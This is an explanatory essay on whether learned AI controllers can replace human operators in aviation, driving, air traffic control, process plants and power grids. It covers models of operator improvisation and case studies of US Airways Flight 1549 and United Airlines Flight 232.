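# Replacing human operators with AI controllers: what human improvisation contributes to safety

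## What operators do, and what changes when a learned controller takes over

An operator is a person who runs a technical system in real time and can change what it does. Pilots, drivers, train dispatchers, air traffic controllers and power station control room staff are all operators. Engineers have been handing parts of this work to machines for more than a century, starting with devices that held a ship or an aircraft on a steady heading. For most of that time, they wrote every rule for these machines in advance. Some newer systems instead use a learned controller, which is software that learns a rule for choosing actions from a large body of recorded or simulated practice supplied by its developers. Learned controllers do much of the driving in the driverless taxis that now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities.

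Besides routine work, operators handle failures, weather and combinations of events that the designers and procedure writers did not foresee, sometimes by improvising. Replacing operators therefore raises the question of how much of the system's safety came from this work, and whether anything else can provide it. The replacement's average performance is not enough to answer that question.

### The control loop

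A controller, human or machine, repeatedly senses a system's condition through instruments, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the condition, and the next reading shows by how much. Engineers call this cycle a control loop.

In a pressurised-water nuclear plant, water carries heat away from the reactor, and a tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure high enough to stop that water from boiling. A gauge in the control room shows the water level in the tank. If the level rises above its normal band, the circuit usually holds too much water, and the usual response is to cut the flow into it until the level falls. An automatic controller normally does this. The operator monitors the controller, changes its settings, and takes over when it fails or when the plant gets into a state it cannot handle.

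Each step has its limits. Instruments show only part of the plant's condition. The controller can act only within its action set, meaning the actions technically available to it. Deciding takes time, and time can run out. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, a paper by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues on power grids, railways and air traffic, defines the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. For example, an overloaded transmission line heats up and expands until protective equipment disconnects it. If that will happen in twenty minutes and a power station needs twelve to change its output, the grid operator has eight minutes to decide.

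### Skill, rule and knowledge

How operators decide depends a good deal on how familiar the situation is. Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, divided operators' behaviour into three levels in his 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, and researchers on human performance still use them.

Skill-based behaviour, such as a driver's small steering corrections, runs without conscious attention. The operator treats readings as signals, continuous quantities that the hands follow, and usually cannot explain how this is done. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from a procedure, a colleague or earlier experience. The operator now treats the reading as a sign that a rule applies, for example reducing the flow when the level is high. The operator need not think about why the rule works, and often leaves the goal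 unstated.

Operators turn to knowledge-based behaviour when no stored rule fits. They have to make the goal explicit, form possible plans and test them, either on the plant or mentally, against a model of how the plant works. To do this, they must treat the readings as what Rasmussen called symbols, which are tied to an understanding of what causes what. They can use signs to select or modify a rule, but not to derive a new one or predict how the plant will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

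The levels overlap in practice. A pilot puzzling over an unfamiliar failure is still flying the aircraft by skill, and Rasmussen noted that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based behavior shifts with training and attention.

Conventional automation took over skill-based work first. Autopilots and plant controllers could make continuous corrections because engineers could describe those corrections in equations. Automatic shutdown systems, programmed start-up sequences and flight management computers then took over much of the rule-based work. In 1983 Rasmussen wrote that many technical systems needed no human intervention in their planned functions, yet still depended on staff to cope with "badly structured and probably unforeseen states of affairs". People kept the knowledge-based work and the job of supervising the machines, but supervising gives them little practice at knowledge-based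 work.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how hard that work can be. A valve at the top of the pressuriser stuck open and the reactor lost water through it, while the reading on the level gauge rose. The operators thought the rising level meant too much water, as it usually did, and cut back the emergency supply. In testimony to Congress quoted by Rasmussen, one operator, Frederick, explained that he had interpreted the gauge by the emergency procedure, which was based on the accidents the designers had anticipated. His colleague Faust described the crew looking through several procedures for one that covered what was happening: "It has not been written, in fact." Rasmussen uses the testimony to illustrate how difficult people find it to stop searching for a rule and start reasoning about the plant. The accident supports neither side in the argument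 about replacing operators, because only knowledge-based behaviour could help in the state the plant had reached, and the operators did not manage it for more than two hours.

### What makes a controller "learned"

In simplified form, a conventional autopilot holds altitude by measuring the error *e*, the difference between the selected and actual altitudes, and commanding a pitch change equal to *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (the rate at which *e* is changing). Engineers choose the two constants and calculate how the aircraft will respond. Colleagues and regulators can then review the formula and the logic around it, such as the conditions that engage or disconnect the autopilot.

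A learned controller also turns observations into actions. This is usually written *a* = π(*o*), where *o* stands for the current readings or camera images, *a* for the action and π for the rule that connects them. The difference is that π comes from training. It is usually a neural network, in effect a very long formula, and training sets its thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Developers have two main training methods and often combine them.

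In imitation learning, engineers record operators at work, pairing what the cameras or instruments showed with what the operator did. Training adjusts the controller's parameters to minimize the average mismatch between the action it outputs for each observation and the recorded action. The resulting controller does what the recorded operators tended to do, in circumstances like the recorded ones.

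Reinforcement learning trains the controller through practice, mostly in a simulator, instead of on recordings of operators. Engineers write a scoring rule, which for a car might add points for progress along the route and deduct many for a collision. The controller tries actions, many of them poor at first, and training makes those that led to high scores more likely. Formally, training searches for the π that maximises the expected value of *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ, the sum of the scores at each step of a run. The controller can therefore learn behaviour that no operator has demonstrated, within the limits of what the simulator represents and the scoring rule rewards.

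An engineer can test either kind of controller and inspect every number in it, but neither contains a list of rules for a reviewer to check. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes the change in terms of guarantees. Control engineers have traditionally defined a safe set, a range of states that keeps the system out of danger (a small drone stays below the ceiling, for instance), and designed the controller so that the system never leaves it under nominal conditions. Neural networks and camera-based perception are difficult to verify in this way. The workshop's participants listed responding to events outside any known safe set as a design challenge, and called for designs that draw on the judgement of pilots and operators who may override the system in exceptional conditions. In early 2025, then, a large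 group of specialists did not think that software had already taken over everything operators contribute.

A single fault can also do harm on a larger scale when a learned controller takes over. Alur and colleagues point out that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of the same fault in their decision software. Shared software can also spread improvements faster, since a correction reaches every copy at once, while human operators have to learn one by one.

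### Four degrees of replacement

Software can take over varying amounts of the loop. At the lowest level, it analyses the situation and proposes what to do, and a person decides and acts. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines plan flights with such a tool. The airline's Bret Peyton called it "a decision-making aid" in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) and said the dispatchers took some convincing.

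Under supervised control, the software runs the whole loop while a person on the spot watches and can take over at once. Under control with remote help, nobody sits in the vehicle or at the panel, but someone elsewhere can answer a question or suggest a solution. At the last degree, no human is available, and the learned controller has to deal with everything that happens, aided only by whatever fallback its designers gave it, which is a simple, pre-approved behaviour such as stopping.

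The degrees differ in how much the human already knows when something unforeseen occurs, and in how much time is left to respond. A dispatcher who takes advice has been making the decisions all along. A supervisor has to notice the trouble and then take control from the automatic system, which is called a handover. A remote helper starts later still and sees only what the data link carries. A 2026 report from Senator Markey's office on remote assistance at US self-driving companies concluded from this that a vehicle with no safety driver needs far more rigorous safeguards for its remote assistance than one with a human backup behind the wheel.

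A single system can also move between degrees during a journey. A driverless taxi that loses its data connection has no human available until the connection returns. The same is effectively true of any system in which danger develops faster than a distant person can respond.

### How far each sector has gone

Driverless taxis are well ahead. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By the end of October it was in 15, with London and Tokyo planned (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling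 Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The operating domain, the conditions under which the system is designed and approved to work, can shrink as well as grow. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and brought them back gradually from the end of July.

These taxis run with remote help. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for roughly 43 cars, too few to watch each car continuously. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) says Waymo told Congress that the agents do not drive. In rare circumstances, some US-based staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo said they had never moved a robotaxi in US on-road operations.

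The cars still often need human help. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter. The total includes both trivial queries and real difficulties, so it measures how much the service depends on people but is weak evidence about danger.

In aviation, AI pilots remain experimental. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a 2026 test flight over Rhode Island in a Cessna Caravan equipped with a system from the start-up Merlin Labs. A language-processing model interpreted instructions from a mock air traffic controller and generated the spoken replies. The test pilot said "Authorize", and the aircraft turned to its new course. Later the system flew the approach and landed in a slight crosswind. The radio exchange distinguishes this system from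 conventional automation, which can also fly an approach and land. The system flew under the supervision of the test pilot, who sat in the left seat and authorised the turns.

Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, told CNN that existing cockpit automation has a narrowly defined scope, while newer systems are meant to handle a broader range of unexpected situations. A demonstration in mild weather does not test how they handle those situations. Merlin has completed hundreds of test flights, is working towards certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and has a contract worth more than $100 million to bring its system to the US Air Force's C-130 cargo aircraft. Its chief executive, Matthew George, argues for the technology by saying that human error causes 80% of aviation accidents, but that figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented.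 George himself says pilotless passenger flights are far away.

In American air traffic control, AI so far only advises controllers. The FAA began limited use of a tool called SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning layer that predicts traffic flows from schedules, weather and airport capacity and recommends routes and departure times, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, explains that controllers can follow or ignore the recommendations. The tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, and FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* states that it is not meant to improve safety.

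Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch of the FAA's SMART tool that the government would "slow roll" it. Fifty days later the FAA extended it nationwide. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that 24 House Democrats protested, writing that the planned validation period was 90 days and that the expansion covered all 22 en route centres. On 1 December the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that validation with the airlines was continuing and that the software runs separately from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart. Representative Rick Larsen replied that aviation labour groups were telling lawmakers the opposite. Work can also come to depend on an advisory tool. According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, the lawmakers asked what redundancies would keep air traffic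 control reliable during a SMART outage.

Process plants have controlled individual valves and pumps automatically for decades. Most of the AI now in them recommends settings to the operators, but a few learned controllers run equipment directly. In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR let reinforcement-learning software control a distillation column for 35 days, and ENEOS Materials later adopted the method for regular use. Plants that use such software keep independent shutdown systems, which act when pressure or temperature reaches a fixed limit.

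Power grids rely on people more than any of these do. Mussi and colleagues describe engineers who can reconfigure the network's connections, change which stations generate, limit consumption or draw on batteries. The engineers search for a workable combination by hand and check it in simulation, with few automated assistants. One proposed use of AI is an assistant that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines. Railway operators are exploring a wider range of uses, from joint decisions by dispatcher and software to rescheduling systems that detect a problem, choose a remedy and carry it out while a supervisor adjusts the priorities.

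### The question in three parts

Whether any of these sectors can safely automate further depends on what its operators contribute beyond routine work. "Human judgement" is too vague a term for this contribution because it covers three different things, and a replacement might lack any one of them without lacking the others.

Improvisation is devising and carrying out a new response under time pressure when no prepared procedure fits the situation. The issue is whether a controller can do this when it has only past practice, recorded or simulated, to draw on. A novel action is one that the designers did not provide for the purpose, such as steering an aircraft with its engines after the normal controls have failed. How often does safety depend on such actions, and does the learned controller's action set include them? Domain knowledge is what operators know about how their system works and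 behaves in practice, including what nobody has written down. Some of it may never reach the training data.

Improvisation, novel action and thorough knowledge of a plant don't always occur together. An operator can improvise using only the ordinary controls, in an order that no procedure gives. A crew can take a novel action without improvising it, because another crew worked it out years before and passed it on. Someone who knows a plant thoroughly can still keep looking for the page that covers the emergency, as happened at Three Mile Island. Each of the three may do harm as well as good, so AI models, automatic fallbacks or people on standby would have to make up only the net benefit lost by removing operators.

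## How operators improvise, step by step

Improvisation has a narrower meaning in safety research than in everyday speech. *Safety-Related Improvisation in Led Outdoor Activities* (Trotter, Salmon and Lenne, 2014) defines it as conceiving and carrying out a novel response spontaneously and in real time. *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management* (Mendonça and Wallace, 2007) draws on research into jazz, where musicians compose and perform at once, and describes emergency managers who develop new procedures almost as they use them. Under either definition, a workaround that a team takes a week to design counts as planning, even if it is original.

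A crew that shuts down a burning engine from a checklist is following a procedure worked out beforehand. Deciding which of two checklists applies can be harder, but it is still what Rasmussen calls rule-based behaviour, because the crew ends up with a prepared response. Breaking a rule is not enough to count as improvisation either. A driver who speeds because he is late has a workable rule and ignores it. *Organizational Learning From Hidden Improvisation* (Macpherson, Breslin and Akinci, 2021), a study of British firefighters, describes improvisation as an intentional break from procedure, but ties it to ambiguous circumstances and an immediate problem. An operator can also improvise without breaking any rule when no rule covers the situation.

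Lenné, Salmon and Trotter (2013) note in *Improvisation in Complex Sociotechnical Systems* that people improvise more often because circumstances prevent them from following a known procedure as written than because no procedure exists.

How researchers define improvisation affects how common it appears to be. Trotter, Salmon and Lenne surveyed people who lead groups in outdoor activities, and more than half reported improvising in at least half of their activities. The common reasons were unanticipated environmental conditions and a need for easier procedures. The second reason fits the definition poorly, since a leader who wants an easier procedure may already have a procedure that works. The survey is reasonable evidence that improvisation happens outside rare emergencies, but we can't use it to estimate how often pilots or plant operators improvise, because their work is much more tightly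 scripted.

### The five steps

*Cognitive-level Support for Improvisation in Emergency Response* (Mendonça, Hu and Gu) divides improvisation into two stages: the responding organisation recognises that it has no applicable plan or cannot carry out the one it has, and then assembles a new solution. Assembling a solution involves several tasks, and a person or a machine might manage some and fail at others, so it is more useful to distinguish five steps: recognising that no procedure fits; resetting the goal; searching for resources; composing a response and checking it mentally; and carrying it out and correcting it.

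A fire at a chemical plant in a small town shows all five. Mendonça, Beroggi and Wallace (2001) reconstructed it in *Decision support for improvisation during emergency response operations* from interviews that researchers held soon afterwards with the deputy fire chief and others. An explosion had set Unit One alight, and the fire threatened Unit Two. The deputy chief had no set plan, but he knew the plant's operations and remembered that the two units had a similar structure. In freezing temperatures and a blizzard, his team put water cannon between the fire and Unit Two and doused Unit One, but then the water ran out.

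*Recognise that no procedure fits.* The deputy chief found the well empty and the hoses frozen in place, so the team could not go on as before. Most mismatches are less obvious than an empty well. Mendonça, Hu and Gu warn that a severe event and a short deadline may discourage people from considering that nobody planned for their situation. The 2001 paper cites Karl Weick's study of the Mann Gulch wildfire, which found that teams under some conditions force their view of an emergency to fit one they know how to handle. The operators at Three Mile Island did much the same with their level gauge.

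*Reset the goal.* The team still aimed to keep the fire out of Unit Two, but had to put off dousing Unit One until it had water again. Someone who keeps pursuing the old immediate goal will search for the wrong things.

*Search for resources.* The deputy chief needed another water supply and a way to get rid of the frozen hoses. There was a hydrant nearby, and he requested a forestry truck. Mendonça, Beroggi and Wallace suggest that he may have thought of the truck because he could recall objects by what they can do, not only by what they are normally for.

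*Compose a response and check it mentally.* He realised that moving the frozen hoses would damage them, and planned for this. The team would remove the tips from the frozen hoses, run new hoses from the hydrant, and use the truck to take the old hoses to the station. Clearing an obstruction was familiar, and only the method was new. Much improvisation is like this, with one unfamiliar part in an otherwise ordinary plan.

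*Operators carry out the response and correct it.* The new hoses gave a good flow of water, the smoke and fire diminished, and the team went back to lifting debris and dousing what lay beneath. In *Resilience, Adaptation and Improvisation*, Grøtan, Størseth and colleagues (2008) consider such immediate feedback key because it lets people adjust a response whose effects they could not fully predict. Operators sometimes act before they have a settled plan. Wahlström (2011) observed staff handling incidents at two World Rally Championship events. They reacted to emergency messages at once, without a full view of the situation, and corrected their actions as they understood more.

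The steps often overlap or repeat, and the operator may have to start again if a correction fails. The steps are also partly a reconstruction. In the chemical plant case, the researchers inferred several of the deputy chief's mental processes from what he told the interviewers.

### Searching for a substitute

Mendonça and Wallace expressed their theory as a working computer program. Mendonça, Hu and Gu describe a version built in ACT-R, a software framework that imitates the limits of human information processing. They embedded it in a simulated emergency based on a real cargo ship fire and oil spill. Five people play the coordinator, the police, the fire department, a medical officer and a chemical adviser, and together send vehicles, boats, equipment and personnel to the scene.

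The program takes in a planned course of action and its goal, and outputs an alternative course of action for the same goal. In the published example, the plan is to send a pumper truck from site B to site G, pick up a second resource there, and take both to the emergency at site Z to help control the fire. The program looks up the truck and finds it marked as busy.

It then searches for other vehicles that are free and have a driver. It finds three ambulances, a helicopter and another pumper truck, at site E. The program compares each with the original truck on five equally weighted properties: the kind of object, its general class, the service that controls it, its location and the goals it can serve. The second pumper truck gets the highest score, 0.18, and replaces the original in the plan. If no vehicle with a driver had been free, the program would have searched for one without a driver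 and sent a driver to it. It also prints a trace of its reasoning so that people can compare its steps with their own.

Replacing one fire engine with another is modest improvisation. The paper mentions better examples, such as moving injured people in a school bus or using fire trucks as mobile showers after a chemical exposure. The program would not pick a fire truck for washing people unless a programmer had already listed that use, because it has no way to discover that water pumped to fight fires would also rinse off a chemical.

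Of the five steps, the program covers the search for resources and part of composing a response. A human decides when to abandon the plan. The goal stays fixed, and the program does not check whether the original plan made sense or predict how the fire will behave once the new truck arrives.

Mendonça, Hu and Gu concluded that such support was possible, but so far only in simulated situations such as training exercises. Extreme events are rare, and it is hard to collect data on people's decisions during one. A simulated emergency lets researchers record every message and choice, vary the time pressure, and compare several groups facing the same problem. Mendonça, Hu and Gu were still validating the program against human reasoning when they wrote the paper.

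In *Evaluating support for improvisation in simulated emergency scenarios*, Mendonça, Beroggi and Wallace (2003) tested an earlier support system by giving groups of professional emergency responders from the Port of Rotterdam unexpected problems to solve in simulation. The system may have unevenly influenced how effective their solutions were, but it did not influence how unusual they were. Both systems are decades older than today's AI models, so these results set no limit on what software can do now. They do show that generating alternatives does not by itself make people more inventive or reliably more effective.

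### Recognising a familiar pattern

The psychologist Gary Klein developed a different account in the 1980s after interviewing experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders said they seldom compared options. In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an experienced person recognizes a situation as a familiar type, and so knows which goals are sensible, which cues to watch, what to expect next, and what action is usually taken. They imagine carrying out that action, go ahead if it seems to work, and adjust it or consider another if they find a flaw. They choose the first workable option, even if a longer search would have found a better one.

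Klein's model and Mendonça and Wallace's both begin with an attempt to classify the situation, and Mendonça, Hu and Gu cite Klein on this point. The models differ on where a new response comes from. Klein says it comes from the recognised pattern, so much of the work of finding it is done before the commander starts thinking about options. Mendonça and his co-authors treat the same problem as one of search and assembly, and their program scores several candidates side by side. They also rely much less on mental simulation than Klein does.

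The disagreement matters most when a situation is unfamiliar. Recognition is fast, but it is least useful then and may make people confident in a wrong answer, as in Weick's account of Mann Gulch. Klein's model partly guards against this, because a commander who sees events violate the expectations that came with the pattern has a reason to reconsider what type of situation it is. Searching through resources does not depend on having seen the same emergency before, but it takes time and needs a good description of what each resource can do. Mendonça, Beroggi and Wallace quote Klein as saying that teams can err by departing from a plan inappropriately as well as by sticking to it rigidly.

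### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 struck a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above the ground, shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the plane on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), includes cockpit recordings that make it possible to follow the improvisation almost second by second.

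| Time after the bird strike | What the crew did | Step |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Captain observes that both engines are losing speed | Recognise |
| About 10 seconds | Captain starts the auxiliary power unit | Search for resources |
| 17 seconds | Captain asks for the checklist for loss of thrust in both engines | Try a prepared procedure |
| 22 seconds | Captain reports that the aircraft is turning back to LaGuardia | Reset the goal |
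| 54 seconds | Captain declines a LaGuardia runway and mentions the Hudson | Check a response and reject it |
| About 95 seconds | Captain asks about Teterboro Airport in New Jersey | Search for resources |
| About 130 seconds | Captain rejects Teterboro and chooses the river | Compose a response |
| 153 seconds | First officer reports that an engine has not restarted; captain calls for flaps | Carry out |
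| 212 seconds | Aircraft touches down on the water | Carry out and correct |

The crew had a checklist for the failure of both engines, but Airbus had designed it for use above 20,000 feet. Airbus had judged a double failure most likely at high altitude, because airliners spend most of their time there, and had not considered writing a low-altitude version. The first of the checklist's three parts covered restarting the engines, and the crew never got beyond it. Guidance for a forced landing or ditching came only in the third.

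Within seconds of starting to read the checklist, the first officer saw that it called for 300 knots to restart the engines and said, "we don't have that." The aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* adds that both pilots realised they were too low to gain the speed by diving. They also could not know how badly the birds had damaged the engines. According to the NTSB (2010), engine sensors of the time could detect a problem, but no commercially available engine could diagnose the type of damage.

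The first officer kept working through the restart steps anyway, while the captain flew and looked for somewhere to land. This was a sensible way to divide the work because it gave the restart a chance while preparing for its failure. The captain had nearly 20,000 flying hours. The first officer had only 37 hours on the A320, but he had just finished training on it and found the right page promptly.

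The captain's most useful early decision was to start the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that drives a generator, about half a minute before the first officer began the checklist. The NTSB (2010) concluded that this kept a primary source of electricity available and kept the flight computers in their normal mode, in which they prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. An Airbus simulation showed that this protection was active from 150 feet down to the water, while the captain pulled the nose up for the landing. Part of his improvisation was therefore to keep conventional automation running, and it worked alongside his own judgement.

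The landing was not perfect. In the minute before the captain called for flaps, the aircraft flew mostly at 185 to 193 knots, although about 223 knots would have given the longest glide. It descended to the water at an angle of 3.4 degrees, while the structural certification for ditching assumed about half a degree. When pilots practised the ditching in a simulator, they touched down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees in 11 of 12 usable runs. The exception was an Airbus test pilot, who used a special technique of levelling off just above the surface. The designers' plan for a water landing therefore relied on an angle that pilots could rarely achieve.

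The investigators used an engineering simulator to test whether the captain could have returned to LaGuardia. They discarded five of 20 runs because of bad data or malfunctions. Pilots who turned back immediately after losing thrust landed successfully in eight of the remaining 15 runs.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |

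These pilots knew what was going to happen and did not have to decide anything. When the investigators added a 35-second delay for the time a real crew needs to understand the failure and choose a response, the attempt to reach runway 13 failed. They made only one run with the delay, so the result does not show how often a delayed return would have succeeded. Even so, MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) overstated the findings when it reported that the tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back safely. In the same article, Airbus called a return to runway 13 technically feasible but still thought the pilots had made the right decision.

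The decision depended on the consequences of falling short as well as the average chance of reaching a runway. A glide that fell short would have ended among buildings, while the river was a long, open surface that the captain could be sure of reaching. The NTSB judged that ditching offered the highest probability of survival.

His decisions fit Klein's model better than a scored comparison of options. He considered LaGuardia and dropped it, then did the same with Teterboro, and then chose the river, which he had already mentioned. But the recording captures only what the pilots said, so he may have compared the three silently. Near the end he asked the first officer if he had any ideas, and the first officer answered "actually not."

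The crew did all of this with controls that Airbus had provided, and procedure writers had already considered ditching. The crew improvised by choosing and ordering their actions when the written order no longer suited the time available. Actions that go outside the designed controls raise separate problems. The case also shows that improvisation can lead to new procedures. The NTSB found that the crew would have been more likely to complete a checklist written for low altitude. In its 2010 recommendations, it asked the FAA to require manufacturers to develop one and operators to adopt it. A future crew that has such a checklist will have less to improvise, and so will any software that replaces the crew.

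### What helps an operator improvise

Flight 1549 had advantages that the pilots did not create. The NTSB credited their decisions and teamwork, but also the cabin crew, the nearby rescuers and some luck with equipment. The aircraft carried slides that doubled as rafts because it was equipped for long flights over water, although this route did not require that equipment.

Margaret Trotter's research on outdoor leaders suggests the same. For *Improvisation in Safety Critical Situations*, Trotter, Salmon and Lenne (2013) interviewed 20 leaders using the Critical Decision Method, in which an interviewer takes a person back through a difficult incident in detail. Text-analysis software then grouped the transcripts into 35 concepts under 12 themes. Some themes, such as knowledge and awareness of the situation, were familiar from earlier research, while others, including time and the students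 in the leaders' care, were new.

Trotter, Salmon and Lenne (2014) adapted Rasmussen's Accimap to show how such factors affect one another. An Accimap is a diagram that sets out the causes of an accident in layers, from government and regulators through company management to the people and equipment at the scene, with lines for the influences between them. In *Impromaps*, they drew the same kind of diagram for two cases of improvisation and found factors at every level. The method works whether an improvisation ends well or badly.

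*Distributed Improvisation* (Trotter, Salmon and colleagues, 2018) then applied it to outdoor leaders' accounts of trying to prevent harm. Ten factors most influenced a leader's ability to improvise. Experience, situation awareness and mental simulation belong to the leader, and the other seven are training, equipment, terrain, communication, role responsibilities, organisational culture, and policies and rules. A company that removes the operator therefore removes only part of what made improvisation possible, and it may still have to maintain the rest for the operator's replacement.

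These interviews can show what leaders thought had helped them, but not how often improvisation succeeds, because they did not cover every attempt. Trotter, Salmon and Lenne (2013) acknowledge in *Improvisation*, their review of the field, that improvising can also make an emergency worse.

### The authority to deviate

Operators can improvise freely only if their rules allow it. In the United States, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command the final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating rules in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. Airline flights such as 1549 also come under Part 121, where section 121.557 similarly lets captains deviate from prescribed operating procedures in an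 emergency.

The permission applies only in an emergency and covers only as much deviation as the emergency requires. It covers a captain who lands without clearance because both engines have failed, but not one who uses the emergency to skip an unrelated rule. Under the regulation, the captain judges on the spot how much deviation is enough. If software takes over the captain's decisions, its designers have to either decide in advance which limits it may cross and under what conditions, or give it some way to judge for itself.

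British fire services have a less formal equivalent called dynamic risk assessment, which allows crews to adapt to fast-changing local conditions regardless of standard procedures. Macpherson and colleagues interviewed 59 firefighters and managers in one large fire service and identified 34 incidents that involved improvisation, mostly in attempts to save lives. The improvised actions usually breached a standard procedure. Although crews were allowed to adapt, they often covered up these actions or discussed them only among themselves, for fear of censure.

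Improvisation can look like an admission that the planning was poor. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management*, a paper from the Disaster Research Center in Delaware, describes emergency managers as suspicious of it for this reason, even though it happens in every disaster. In the British fire service, senior managers tended to hear about an improvised action only if it was large, happened often or was connected to other breaches. Whether the service then learned from it depended heavily on middle managers whom the crews trusted enough to tell them what had really happened.

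## Acting outside the designed controls

The crew of Flight 1549 chose well among the controls that Airbus had given them. In some emergencies, none of the actions available to the controller can return the system to safety. Suppose a system is in a dangerous state *s*. Let A be the controller's action set, π the rule it uses to pick actions, and *b* an action not in A. Then A ∪ {*b*} is A with *b* added.

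max over π of P(safe | *s*, A) = 0, if no sequence of actions from A leads from *s* to safety

max over π of P(safe | *s*, A ∪ {*b*}) > 0, if some sequence that also uses *b* does

Training is a search for a better rule for choosing actions from A, but every such rule fails in this state. More data, a larger network or longer practice in a simulator therefore makes no difference, though adding one action to A can help.

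The argument holds strictly only when no existing action offers any chance of safety. In most emergencies some do, and a controller that uses them better may improve safety more than one that has an extra action but handles it badly. The argument still shows why the ability to act in new ways is separate from the ability to choose well among existing actions.

People extend what they can do by using a control for another purpose, altering the equipment, or bringing in outside help and material. Using a control for another purpose does not strictly enlarge A if the operator could already move that control. For example, a pilot can always push one throttle forward and pull another back. Software that replaces an operator often cannot use controls in such unusual ways, because its designers usually connect it only to the controls it needs for its job and limit what it may command.

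### Steering a DC-10 with its engines

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board when a fan disk in the DC-10's tail engine broke apart. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), fragments cut the pipes of two hydraulic systems, and the engine's break-up tore away parts of the third. Pilots steer with the elevators (which raise and lower the nose), the ailerons (which roll the wings) and the rudder. The DC-10 moved all of these by hydraulic pressure, with no manual linkage as a backup. Any one of the three systems would have been enough to fly and land, but with all three gone, the control column did nothing. Douglas (the manufacturer), the FAA and United had all considered this failure too unlikely to need a procedure.

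The aircraft was already entering a descending right turn. The captain, Al Haynes, reduced power on the left engine, and the wings began to level. Of the five steps of improvisation, the search for a resource took moments, and carrying out the response took most of the next 44 minutes. United's maintenance centre in San Francisco had no instructions beyond those the crew already had. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling in first class, offered to help. Haynes had him inspect the wings from the cabin and then work the throttles, with one hand on each.

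Unequal thrust turns an aircraft indirectly. If the right engine pushes harder than the left, the nose swings left and air meets the aircraft at an angle. Because the wings sweep back and tilt upwards, this air lifts the right wing more than the left. The aircraft rolls left, and the bank then turns it left. Flight 232's damage made it pull constantly to the right, so Fitch needed unequal thrust even to fly straight.

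Pitch is harder to control. The wing engines hang below the aircraft's centre of gravity, so more power tends to raise the nose and less power lets it fall. But an aircraft with a fixed tail also tends to return to the speed at which its lift balances its weight. If it flies too slowly, the nose drops and it gains speed, then lift, then height, until it slows again. This slow rise and fall, called the phugoid, takes about a minute per cycle in a large jet. Pilots normally stop it with the elevator, almost without noticing. Flight 232's crew had to stop it with power, adding thrust as the nose started down and removing it as the nose started up. Mistimed thrust makes the swing larger, and the crew also had to use the same two throttles to control direction.

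The NTSB estimated that a change of thrust took 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect on the flight path. The crew also could not slow the aircraft for landing in the usual way. Controllers had intended it to land on a runway of nearly 9,000 feet, but left turns were difficult, so Haynes accepted a closed runway of 6,600 feet that lay ahead. In the last 20 seconds the aircraft averaged 215 knots and was descending at 1,620 feet per minute, or 27 feet per second. At about 100 feet the nose dropped and the right wing went down. The crew then had less than four seconds, far too little time to correct the aircraft's path with thrust. The wing tip hit first, and the aircraft rolled over and burned. The crash killed 112 people, one of whom died a month later, and 184 survived.

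Investigators later programmed a DC-10 simulator with the aircraft's recorded behaviour and asked airline captains, instructors and test pilots to land it. The pilots could generally control speed, touchdown point, direction, attitude or descent rate one at a time, but almost never all at once. The NTSB called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event" and concluded that training would not help. It judged that the damaged aircraft was flyable but could not have made a successful runway landing, and that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

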